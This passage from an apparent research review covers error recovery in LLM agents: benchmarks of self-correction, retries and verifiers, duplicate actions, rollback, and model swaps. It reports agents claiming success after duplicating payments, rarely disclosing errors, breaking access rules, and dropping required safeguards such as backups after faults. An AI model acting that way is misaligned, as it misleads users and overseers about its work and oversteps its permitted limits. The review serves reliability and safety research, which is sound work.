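| Help | Corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
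|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair guidance | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model at every level. Policy compliance and disclosure count towards a complete recovery only on τ²-bench.

Most models did no better after being told about an error, so failing to detect it cannot be their only problem. Telling them its exact location also made little difference, even though the faulty action was in the conversation they could read. In a further test on 18 BFCL checkpoints, the open-weight models received the exact tool calls that would repair the damage. They corrected the error in only 74 of 180 runs and completed the recovery in 33.

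Some errors could not be fixed by any model. Before the test, Dokme and colleagues labelled each checkpoint according to whether a fix existed:

- **Demonstrated (57 checkpoints).** They carried out a sequence of permitted actions that corrected the error.
- **Proven impossible (15 checkpoints).** The environment's code showed that no available operation could correct it.
- **Unknown (57 checkpoints).** They had neither a working fix nor a proof that none exists.

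Models corrected no errors from the impossible group and only four from the unknown group. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32% of recoveries without help and 54% with guidance. The lower figures of 16% and 27% understate its ability to recover because they count impossible repairs as failures. Even where a fix has been demonstrated, the agent may not have had the information to find it or been able to finish the rest of the task. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, 12 were never corrected by any model.

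Passing the task test did not reliably show that an agent had repaired its error. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original task test left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In a supporting study with three runs per checkpoint, GPT-5.5 passed the τ²-bench task test in 36 of 54 unaided runs but corrected none of the errors, although each error had a demonstrated fix. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 27 of 54 under the same conditions.

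Corrections could also be temporary. With guidance, open-weight models corrected the error at some point in 57 BFCL runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them, after actions the user had not requested. Nine of those ten runs ended with the error uncorrected. In another test, the software repaired the damage before the model continued, and models undid the repair in 20 of 180 runs. A check made immediately after a repair can therefore miss a later reversal.

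SecondChance may underestimate what current models can do. Models that can reason before acting ran with reasoning switched off or at a low setting, and most continued from another model's history. The main study also ran each combination of model, checkpoint and help only once. But more reasoning would not necessarily enable models to repair their errors, since many failed even when the guidance had already diagnosed the error.

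### Why another study found much more recovery

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *When to Intervene?*. They examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate desktop applications and websites, and found 1,403 errors. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the longest took 78.

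In their dataset, ReInBench, an error counts as recovered once the agent has removed the immediate obstacle, even if the task later fails. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every mark. In one example, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site. An agent also makes an error if it switches between two product pages without learning anything new, and the error ends when it chooses a product.

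The looser definition explains only a small part of the gap. If SecondChance counted every corrected error as a recovery, GPT-6.1-sol's unaided recovery rate would rise from 16% to 21%, and the rate for all models would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%. ReInBench's definition is even looser, because it counts a workable detour as a recovery.

Excluding errors without a known fix makes more difference for the best model in SecondChance, GPT-6.1-sol. Across all runs without repair guidance, it corrected 43% of the τ²-bench and BFCL errors that had a demonstrated fix, while the other models corrected 8% or less. GPT-6.1-sol's rate is close to the 45.6% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on ReInBench's desktop tasks, but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 65.9%.

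Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of models, since most in SecondChance are open-weight and ran with little or no reasoning. But GPT-5.5 also corrected nothing in its 54 unaided τ²-bench runs, so a capable model is not enough. The kind of error and the feedback after it probably matter a lot. An agent that types into the wrong field can see the mistake in the next screenshot, while one that enables roaming on the wrong line gets a message that the change succeeded. SecondChance contains only errors that left damage in stored data, while ReInBench also includes slips and detours that left none.

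An invented example shows how much the mix can matter. Suppose 70 of 100 errors are visible on the next screen and agents repair 75% of them, while the other 30 are silent and agents repair 5%:

0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 5% = 54%

Agents could therefore recover from almost no silent errors and still have an overall recovery rate close to ReInBench's desktop figure. Duan and colleagues do not report recovery separately for visible and silent errors, so we cannot determine the actual mix from their data.

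Another desktop study supports this explanation. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) collected 619 failed runs and had agents take over at points up to 25 steps after the decisive error, without warning them about it. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any tested distance, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

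These agents had screenshots, so desktop feedback alone does not produce high recovery rates. In 78.1% of cases, the error became evident only three or more steps later, with a median of 17 steps. For instance, an agent may choose records from the wrong year and build a spreadsheet from them before anything looks odd. But Hu and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one that the agent did not undo. This excludes errors that agents had already repaired, so the study's recovery rates are bound to look worse than ReInBench's, which include such repairs.

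Visible feedback may also contribute to the difference between desktop and web tasks in ReInBench, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The web tasks used different agent software and a different model, GPT-5. Their records also lack the original screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some recoveries.

A like-for-like comparison would test the same models, at the same reasoning settings, on the same errors, and allow the same number of further steps. It would label each error by how soon it became visible, whether it changed stored data, and whether a fix existed. The researchers would score each continuation under both definitions of recovery. They would also need several runs per error and a sample in which errors appear in their natural proportions, including those that agents repaired at once. Runs without an error would show how often agents "repair"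 something already correct.

SecondChance's 4,568 source attempts could supply part of this comparison. If the same researchers marked every error and recovery in them by ReInBench's rules, they could count how many errors agents repaired before their histories became useful test cases, then compare those repairs with the 129 selected errors under one definition.

### Is self-correction already useful?

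The strongest argument for self-correction is that agents can fix many errors quickly and without a separate checking system. On the desktop tasks where all three of ReInBench's models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interrupting an agent after every error would therefore often be unnecessary. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every marked error, compared with 20.6% of runs with no recovery. Easier tasks may have made both recovery and completion more likely, so this difference does not show how much recovery itself helped.

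Training and instructions may also bring out abilities that agents do not use on their own. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) disturbed desktop agents mid-task and tested whether they returned to the earlier state. The agents rarely did so unprompted. Success rose more than tenfold when a separate recovery policy received a picture of the target screen and information about hidden settings. Hu and colleagues trained a model on examples of successful recoveries, and its average error awareness rose from 19.9% to 35.2%.

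Duan and colleagues suggest letting agents continue when recovery is likely and helping them when it is not. Their predictor identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that agents would not recover from, depending on the model. A pipeline that waited whenever it predicted recovery would therefore leave 25% to 41% of these errors without help. The predictor also received the step where the error occurred, which a pipeline would first have to find.

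The evidence is mixed on whether agents meet the four conditions for a trustworthy recovery. They require the pipeline to produce a correct result or report that it has none. In ReInBench, agents failed to complete the task in 40% of the runs where they recovered from every marked error. Runs with partial recovery had a completion rate of 18.0%, no better than runs with no recovery. These figures do not show how many of the failures the agents reported.

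A full repair must also undo the damage. ReInBench accepts a valid alternative path as a recovery, so an agent could reach its goal and still leave an unwanted file behind. Bang and colleagues use a stricter test. They repeat the remaining actions of a successful run from the repaired state and check whether the result matches the original. This can reveal a changed hidden setting even when the screen looks the same as before.

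Dokme and colleagues examined 30 BFCL runs state by state. In nine, including the one with the mistaken stock order, the error became impossible to correct as soon as the agent took the wrong action. In 14 others, it remained correctable until the end of the run. Self-correction can help in those 14, but only a check before the action would prevent the damage in the nine.

Agents rarely corrected the error, but they usually followed the rules when they did. In the supporting τ²-bench study, models corrected the error in 260 of 1,728 runs, and only three of those 260 broke a policy's consent requirement. However, agents often made the repair itself without asking the user. When GPT-6.1-sol knew where the error was, 32 of its 54 runs were complete recoveries, but only two of those would have counted if the repair had required the user's agreement. When guidance told it to ask, 43 of 44 complete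 recoveries still counted under that condition. Operators who want agents to get consent before repairs should therefore say so explicitly.

### Does the agent tell the user?

The evidence that agents repair their own errors is weakest on disclosure to the user. On τ²-bench errors with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs without repair guidance, and no other model did so in more than 6%. These figures combine runs where the agent got no help, runs where it was told that an error had occurred, and runs where it was also told where the error was. The 74% is therefore not the rate at which GPT-6.1-sol disclosed errors unprompted. The other models rarely disclosed errors, even though they were told that one had occurred in two thirds of the runs.

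With guidance, six models told the user about the error in more than 60% of runs, but they did not necessarily correct it. GPT-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs and corrected it in none. A language model judged these acknowledgements, and Dokme and colleagues did not have people validate its judgements. Even so, the gap between 74% and 6% is too large for a few doubtful judgements to explain.

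ReInBench does not measure whether agents disclose their errors. In 172 of its 725 recoveries, the researchers could not find a point where the agent recognised its error. That may be harmless when the agent was only choosing between product pages, but an agent that has not recognised an error is unlikely to report it. Users may also miss the error. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 people encountered at least one operational error while using an agent, and many users of OpenAI's Operator did not realise that errors had occurred.

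A model that usually admits failure may do so far less often after being retrained with the same method. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times with the same method to combine four numbers into an expression with a given value. The training rewarded correct solutions but not admissions of failure. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of accuracy.

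The researchers also resumed training one half-trained model ten times, changing only the randomness. The final disclosure rates ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread among eight such tests. In versions with seven billion parameters, false claims of success made up between 2% and 59% of failures, though accuracy also varied more at that size. Solving a single arithmetic puzzle is also very different from managing customer accounts as an agent.

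Feng and colleagues were able to make disclosure more consistent by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour after a failed answer. This reduced accuracy in their smallest models but slightly increased it in the seven-billion-weight models. Without such a safeguard, an operator can't assume a new model version will report errors as reliably as the old one, even if it completes the same share of tasks. The orchestrator could report some repairs itself by recording when a later tool call reverses an earlier one, but this would miss errors that the agent noticed and left in place.

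## Do retries and other automatic recoveries make the delivered output more reliable?

Retries usually increase the number of correct outputs, but they don't by themselves make a delivered output more likely to be correct. An orchestrator retries only after a failure it can detect, so it never repeats an attempt that went wrong silently.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability c, fails loudly with probability l and is silently wrong with probability s. The orchestrator repeats the attempt after every loud failure and delivers the first output that arrives without an error message. If the attempts are independent and have no limit, then

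chance of a correct output = c + l × c + l² × c + … = c/(1 − l) = c/(c + s)

and the chance of a silently wrong output is s/(c + s). With c = 0.70, l = 0.20 and s = 0.10, the results are as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Correct | Silently wrong | Stopped and reported | Wrong share of delivered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
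| 3 | 86.8% | 12.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| No limit | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

Out of every 100 runs, unlimited retries turn 20 loud failures into 17.5 correct outputs and 2.5 silently wrong ones. This is worthwhile unless a wrong output does more than seven times as much harm as a correct one does good. But a delivered report is as likely to be wrong as before.

The constant 12.5% depends on every task being equally hard. Suppose instead that 80% of tasks are easy, with a 0.80 probability of a correct output, 0.15 of a loud failure and 0.05 of a silent error, and 20% are hard, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The averages are still 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but unlimited retries now leave 14.7% of outputs silently wrong, because hard tasks fail loudly more often and so make up more of the retries.

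Attempts by the same agent may not be independent either. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) points out that a failed attempt stays in the agent's input when the agent retries. If that attempt contains a wrong value, the model may repeat it, as in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues. Restarting with a clean input avoids this, but that input has no record of any changes the first attempt made to a file or database.

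### Retrying until a verifier accepts

A verifier can reject some silently wrong answers and so trigger retries that would not otherwise happen. It can also accept a wrong answer, and every further attempt gives it another chance to do so. Suppose it accepts 40% of wrong answers and the task has no correct answer, perhaps because the data no longer exist. The chance that five attempts end with a wrong answer being delivered is

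1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

or 92%. With unlimited attempts, the pipeline would almost certainly deliver a wrong answer eventually.

An example with a mix of tasks shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tasks have an answer that the agent finds 80% of the time, and the other 100 have no answer. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | Stopped and reported |
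|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 112 | 168 |
| 2 | 806 | 145 | 49 |
| 3 | 817 | 160 | 23 |
| 5 | 818 | 174 | 8 |

The second attempt adds 86 correct outputs and 33 wrong ones. The third adds about 10 correct and 15 wrong, so it does more harm than good if a wrong output is as harmful as a correct one is useful. A fixed limit on attempts, called a retry budget, prevents this only if the pipeline can also stop and report that it has no result. If it has to deliver its last attempt instead, it would pass on an answer that the verifier had just rejected.

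*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern when language models wrote programs and human-written tests checked them. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the remaining hard tasks, a program that passed the tests was more likely to have a hidden bug. When the researchers assigned a penalty to such bugs, the benefit of more attempts soon shrank and even became negative.

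*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a limit on how much success is lost when a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Compared with a verifier that never does, the loss is at most the number of attempts multiplied by the average rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. For five attempts, the limit is five percentage points if that rate is 1%, but it exceeds 100 points, and so guarantees nothing, if the rate is 40%.

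Having the verifier check the same answer several times and taking a majority vote may not help. If the verifier always accepts the same 40% of wrong answers, repeating the check changes nothing. If it accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three independent verdicts would accept that answer 65% of the time.

### Retrying an action that may already have happened

Repeating a calculation is harmless, but repeating a payment may charge a customer twice. After a timeout, an agent cannot tell whether the service never received the request or carried it out and only the confirmation was lost.

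*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in LIMBO, a simulation of six services that includes billing, mail and software deployment. Nine models worked through 25,930 episodes with twelve types of fault, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. An episode counted as an exactly-once success only if the agent completed the task and no action took effect more times than required. A refunded double charge still counted as a duplicate because the customer had paid twice before the refund.

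When the service had carried out the request and only the confirmation got lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes and weaker models in 18%. The strongest models looked up the current state first and saw that the action had already happened. When the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and even the strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%.

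Better reasoning cannot tell an agent whether a request was lost or only delayed. If an agent sends a payment and receives a timeout, the payment might never happen, or it might happen in an hour. Until then, everything the agent can look up is the same in both cases. To complete the task within the hour when the payment is lost, the agent must send it again, so it will also send it again when the payment is only delayed, and pay twice. Waiting longer before retrying solves this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

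An idempotency key is a unique label attached to a request. The service carries out only one request with each label, so an agent can retry without risking a duplicate, even if it doesn't know whether the first attempt went through. When Li let every action that changes data accept a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Exactly-once success rose to 99% when a program attached keys automatically and all the services accepted them.

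*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) adds evidence that ordinary software should manage the keys. It gave models a valid key and an extra one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always reused the valid key. The test had only four synthetic tasks, but it shows that a small change in wording can determine whether a retry is safe.

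In LIMBO, automatic retries that the agent could not see lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Agents reported success in 90% of episodes where they had duplicated an action, so their reports gave users little chance of finding the mistake. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that task success can hide unsafe steps along the way. In its tests, a program that checked the external state before allowing a retry significantly reduced duplicates in every setting. Li's results suggest that such a program would still miss requests that arrive late.

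### Matching the recovery to the failure

An orchestrator can also choose a different recovery for each type of failure. The design by Suresh Babu and Agrawal monitors each step for failure signals, infers the likely cause, applies a suitable action and verifies the outcome. For example, it responds to a timeout by waiting and retrying, to outdated documents by searching again, and to contradictory evidence by consulting an independent source. It tries small local repairs before replanning the whole task. Limits on attempts, time and cost determine when it hands the task to a person, delivers a reduced result or stops.

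Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested this design on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and no live language model. With visible faults such as timeouts and malformed replies, it succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retries alone and 93.8% for replanning from scratch. Its advantage was largest when few attempts were available.

| Task success with | 1 recovery attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
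|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing orchestrator | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Replanning from scratch | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retries alone | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Part of this advantage came from diagnosing the cause of the fault. In a separate test, removing the diagnosis lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%. Removing the verifier made no difference, because every fault already produced a visible signal.

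When the tools returned wrong but plausible values, the orchestrator without the verifier and the four simpler methods failed silently in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs. The self-healing design had the highest rate because its other components had no signal to act on. But none of these methods recovered from any fault in this test, so the differences between them probably reflect which faults each one happened to receive. With the verifier, silent failures fell to 0% and task success rose to 100%.

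That zero depends on a verifier that was almost perfect for the faults in the test. It made 1.14 checks per run on average, and 13.9% of runs needed a recovery. These figures fit a verifier that accepted every sound output, rejected every false one and usually needed only one further check after a rejection. Suppose 15% of attempts are silently wrong. A verifier that accepted 40% of the wrong ones would leave about 6.6% of delivered outputs wrong, even if it never rejected a correct one:

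0.15 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.15 × 0.6) ≈ 0.066

The simulated faults also made recovery easier. They came from templates, and a retry could return a correct value, whereas repeating a query to a database that limits how much it returns would not. Suresh Babu and Agrawal say their result of zero applies only to their fault templates.

In a smaller test, a live language model chose the tools and wrote the answers, but the tools were still simulated. Retrying, replanning and the self-healing design each succeeded in 30 of 30 runs, so this test gives no evidence that one is better. In another comparison, the self-healing design succeeded in 30 of 30 runs with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it, but a difference of one run is almost no evidence of how much the verifier helps. The live test does show that the recovery loop can work with a real model.

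### Replacing a tool

If a tool is unavailable, an orchestrator can switch to another with the same function, such as sending a text message instead of an email. Many workflows have fixed fallback paths, but their designers may not have planned for two failures at once. Eight tools that can each be up or down have 2^8 = 256 possible combinations.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) compared such a workflow with a router that calculates a new path after each failure. The router represents tools as nodes in a graph and gives each connection a weight. When a tool fails, the router sets the weights of that tool's connections to infinity and finds the remaining path with the lowest total weight. If no path is left, it calls a language model to choose a reduced goal or hand the task to a person.

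The fixed workflow handled single failures well but silently dropped a step in 3 of 19 scenarios. In one, it issued a refund but never told the customer, because email and text messaging were both down. In another, it booked flights and a hotel but sent no confirmation. The router and an agent that used a language model for every decision both completed or escalated every scenario correctly, but the agent needed 123 model calls and the router needed 9.

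A fixed workflow could catch the missing notification, whatever caused it, with a final check that the customer has received a message. A workflow with three required steps needs only three such checks, so Bholani's argument that a fixed workflow could catch such omissions only by listing the combinations of failures in advance seems too pessimistic.

The router's record of no silent failures also covers only failures its monitors can detect. The tools and the language model were simulated, and no tool returned incorrect data.

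### Replacing a source

A replacement source may differ from the original even if its title is the same. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether web agents notice such differences. A user asks for a fact from a particular page, but a dead link, login page, paywall or similar barrier blocks it throughout the task. The agent may find an exact copy in an archive, another version such as a preprint, or a look-alike with a similar title but no reliable connection to the original.

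Under the benchmark's rules, the agent should use an exact copy if it can reach one. If only another version is available, the agent may use it but must tell the user. If neither is available, the agent must give no answer and correctly explain what blocked it. It must also respect access rules, for instance by not bypassing a paywall.

Liu and colleagues built a closed web environment with 225 requests, each in three variants: no barrier, a barrier with a legitimate alternative, and a barrier without one. Exact copies contain the right value and every other version and look-alike contains a different one, so the answer shows which source the agent used. Across 13 models, average success fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them.

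| Model | Success without a barrier | Success with a barrier | Found a legitimate source | Honest when none existed | Broke an access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
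| Average of all 13 | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

MiniMax-3.1-Flash had the highest success rate without barriers and the second lowest with them. It found legitimate sources more often than Claude Haiku 5.5 but rarely reported that none existed. When other versions or look-alikes were available alongside the best source, the 13 models handled the choice correctly in only 31.9% of tasks on average.

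An agent that gave no answer but named the wrong barrier also failed the honesty measure, so the 58.0% honesty rate doesn't mean that agents invented answers in the other 42% of cases. The environment was also deliberately difficult, because its top search results were mostly look-alikes. On barriers recorded from real websites, average success was 63.4% and GPT-6.1-sol reached 86.2%, but agents also broke access rules more often, in 17.7% of tasks.

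More searching did not always help. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took more than 37 steps on average when no legitimate source existed, while GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 took fewer than 10. Giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the access rules and a checklist to complete before answering raised its success rate when it faced barriers from 57.8% to 70.7%, and its honesty rate when no source existed from 68.4% to 82.7%. Part of the problem is therefore that agents lack instructions on what counts as an acceptable substitute, which an operator can easily provide.

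### Safeguards that get lost in recovery

An agent can also recover by skipping a safeguard and still produce the right result. Suppose a workflow must back up a file before changing it, and the backup service fails. If the agent changes the file anyway, it may produce the document the user wanted, and checking that document won't show that the backup is missing.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models on file changes, uploads and database queries that required such safeguards. After a fault, agents dropped a safeguard in 50 runs and still completed the task in 39 of them (78%). They dropped a safeguard in 16.5% of runs when the fault affected the safeguard itself and in 3.6% when the fault's position was random.

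Even without an injected fault, 33.5% of runs lacked a required safeguard, often because an agent had skipped it from the start. Recovery was therefore not the only cause, and an operator needs to enforce safeguards throughout the task, not only after a failure.

Ma and colleagues did this with a program outside the model that checks the conditions immediately before each sensitive action. They observed no lost safeguards in the 576 runs scheduled with this program and 97 in the 288 scheduled without it. Blocking unsafe actions sometimes left the task unfinished. Under faults, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of tasks when the program only blocked actions, and 64% when the program also pointed the model to a permitted alternative.

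### Undoing the damage

When corruption comes to light after later stages have used it, a correct new result repairs only part of the damage. Three techniques deal with the rest:

- **Restoring a checkpoint** returns the pipeline's own data to a saved earlier state.
- **A compensating action** offsets something that has already happened outside the pipeline, as a refund offsets a payment.
- **Invalidation** marks a corrupted value, and everything calculated from it, as unusable.

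Suppose the sales pipeline has four stages. On Monday, stage 1 saves only half of the sales table. Stage 2 adds up the rows and gets $32,000 instead of $48,750. Stage 3 writes a report that compares this total with last year's figure from a separate file. Stage 4 mails the report and orders one unit of stock for every $50 of sales, so it orders 640 units instead of 975. On Tuesday, a check finds that rows are missing.

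Restoring a checkpoint saved after stage 2 would not help, because it already contains the false total. Restoring one saved before stage 1 and rerunning the pipeline might produce the right report, but stage 4 would order another 975 units. The company would then have 1,615 units on order, and its managers would have two conflicting reports with no explanation.

A record of which values each stage used makes a more precise repair possible:

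| Item | Used the half table? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Saved sales table | It is the half table | Mark it as invalid and fetch all the rows |
| Total of $32,000 | Yes | Recalculate it as $48,750 |
| Last year's figure | No | Keep it |
| Written report | Yes | Withdraw and rewrite it |
| Mail to the managers | Yes | Send a correction |
| Order for 640 units | Yes | Order 335 more |

The pipeline should invalidate all the affected items before it recalculates any of them. Otherwise another program could read the old total during the repair. If the database again returns only half the rows, invalidation is still useful because it removes an unreliable total, and the pipeline can then report that it has none.

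This method fails if the record is incomplete. An agent might have stored the sentence "September sales were weak" in its long-term memory without noting where it came from. A search for everything based on the half table would miss that sentence, which could then influence next month's order. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a repair method that withdraws everything derived from an invalid source and restores only items that have passed a new check. According to the survey, this requires a complete record of origins, which summaries often destroy.

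After an agent is restored from a checkpoint, its language model may word a request differently, which can cause an action to be repeated. In *ACRFence* (2026), Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates a new reference number for a payment it has already made, so the bank processes the payment again. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. They therefore recommend recording the results of irreversible actions and reusing them after a restore instead of sending the requests again.

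Even resuming a paused workflow can repeat an action. In a live test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a tool ran once after an approval. When the workflow was resumed a second time with a changed decision, it ran the tool again with the old value. A person trying to correct a wrong decision this way would have repeated the wrong action. In another test, on a different framework, an agent that had already made a charge did not repeat it after its session was restored.

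Compensating actions also have limits, because someone must define one for each step and some effects cannot be undone. For example, the pipeline can increase a stock order, but it cannot reverse the fact that managers have already read Monday's report.

Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined offer any form of rollback. That count includes restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an action in the outside world, so the hardest kind is rarer still. They found no study that reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored state has been corrupted, or what resources it requires. SecondChance measures whether agents can repair wrong bookings and other application data, but not whether a system can remove a false belief from an agent's memory along with everything based on it. Ding and colleagues mention two recent metrics that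 could help measure recovery, one for how accurately memory can be recovered and another for how long a group of agents takes to detect and recover from faulty reasoning.

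## What changes when the replacement is a learned model?

A learned model can return output in the same format as the component it replaces and still behave differently. Classical designs for fault-tolerant software avoid this problem by setting conditions that a replacement must meet. Brian Randell described one such design, the recovery block, in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975). A recovery block has a primary program, one or more alternates and an acceptance test. The system saves its state, runs the primary and tests the result. If the result fails, it restores the saved state and runs the next alternate, which has to pass the same test. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error.

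Suppose a recovery block sorts a list of payments. Its acceptance test could check that the amounts are in ascending order and that their sum has not changed. The test can miss two wrong amounts that add up to the right sum, but it works the same way whichever program did the sorting.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller operates a machine and a simpler one stands by as its replacement. The assurance comes from the replacement, which engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the proven control laws of the older 747.

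A fallback model meets neither condition by default. It is often as complex as the model it replaces, and engineers can't verify it as they would a simple controller because nobody has a full specification of a language model's behaviour. There may be an acceptance test, but one that checks only the format gives little evidence about behaviour. In the sales pipeline, a fallback model whose total must match an independent row count and control total comes close to a proper recovery block, but there is no comparable test for its written explanation of why sales fell.

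### What can change behind the same format

A replacement model with similar accuracy can make very different errors. In the broken-tool experiments of Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, but Claude Haiku 4.5 produced more than three times as many fabrications under the same faults.

Refusals can change too, and some pipelines depend on them. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied coding models that recommend nonexistent Python packages. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package. The weaker of their two models refused 6 of 10 prompts written to provoke such a recommendation. A more compliant replacement would answer more requests but could remove this protection.

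A fallback model that takes over mid-task also has to work from a history that another model wrote. If the orchestrator presents that history as the new model's own earlier replies, the blind spot that Tsui measured may make the new model less likely to correct errors in it, although he did not test a change of model. The new model may also misinterpret the old model's notes. For example, if the old model wrote "payment done" after sending a request, the new one may proceed as if the bank had confirmed the payment.

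Finally, later stages may use thresholds that engineers tuned to the old model. Suppose a stage mails an answer automatically if the model's confidence score is at least 0.8, and otherwise passes it to a person. The table gives invented results for 1,000 answers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 850 | 880 |
| Answers mailed automatically | 700 | 960 |
| Wrong answers mailed automatically | 35 | 100 |
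| Wrong answers passed to a person | 115 | 20 |

The new model is more accurate, but it assigns high confidence more readily. As a result, nearly three times as many wrong answers go out without review, and no component reports a problem.

### Swapping a model with and without recalibration

*Route, Communicate, and Reason* (Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2026) measured a similar effect in GRADE, a system of six agents that run on three small language models. Small neural networks called gates determine which agents work on a question, which of them exchange information, and which contributions to discard. One gate estimates the value of each contribution from 0 to 1 and drops those below 0.35.

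The gates receive each agent's message as a list of numbers. A different model produces numbers with a different average and spread, so a contribution that should score above 0.35 may fall below it. GRADE corrects for this with a calibration map for each agent:

adjusted message = γ × (message − mean) ÷ standard deviation + β

After a swap, the system re-estimates the replaced agent's map from 64 questions and leaves everything else unchanged. Before the swaps, GRADE answered 78.2% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

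| Replaced model | Replacement | Accuracy in first batch after swap | Accuracy in tenth batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-7B | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Any | Any, without recalibration | 60.1% | 71.4% |

Without recalibration, the share of wrong answers rose from 21.8% to 39.9%. A mismatch between the new model and the rest of the system better explains the losses in the other rows than a weaker replacement does. Weakness can't explain them, because accuracy recovered to about 78% by the tenth batch with the same replacement models. Accuracy also fell at first both when GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen2.5-7B and when Qwen2.5-7B replaced GPT-4o-mini.

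Recalibrating on 64 questions did not make a swap safe immediately. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was still 8.9 points below its old level in the first batch and took nine batches to come within half a point of it. Ghosh and Chakraborty attribute this to the new model's lower confidence, which affected the gate that discards contributions. The 18-point loss without recalibration is hard to generalise because they don't name the pair of models behind it and most pipelines have no learned gates of this kind.

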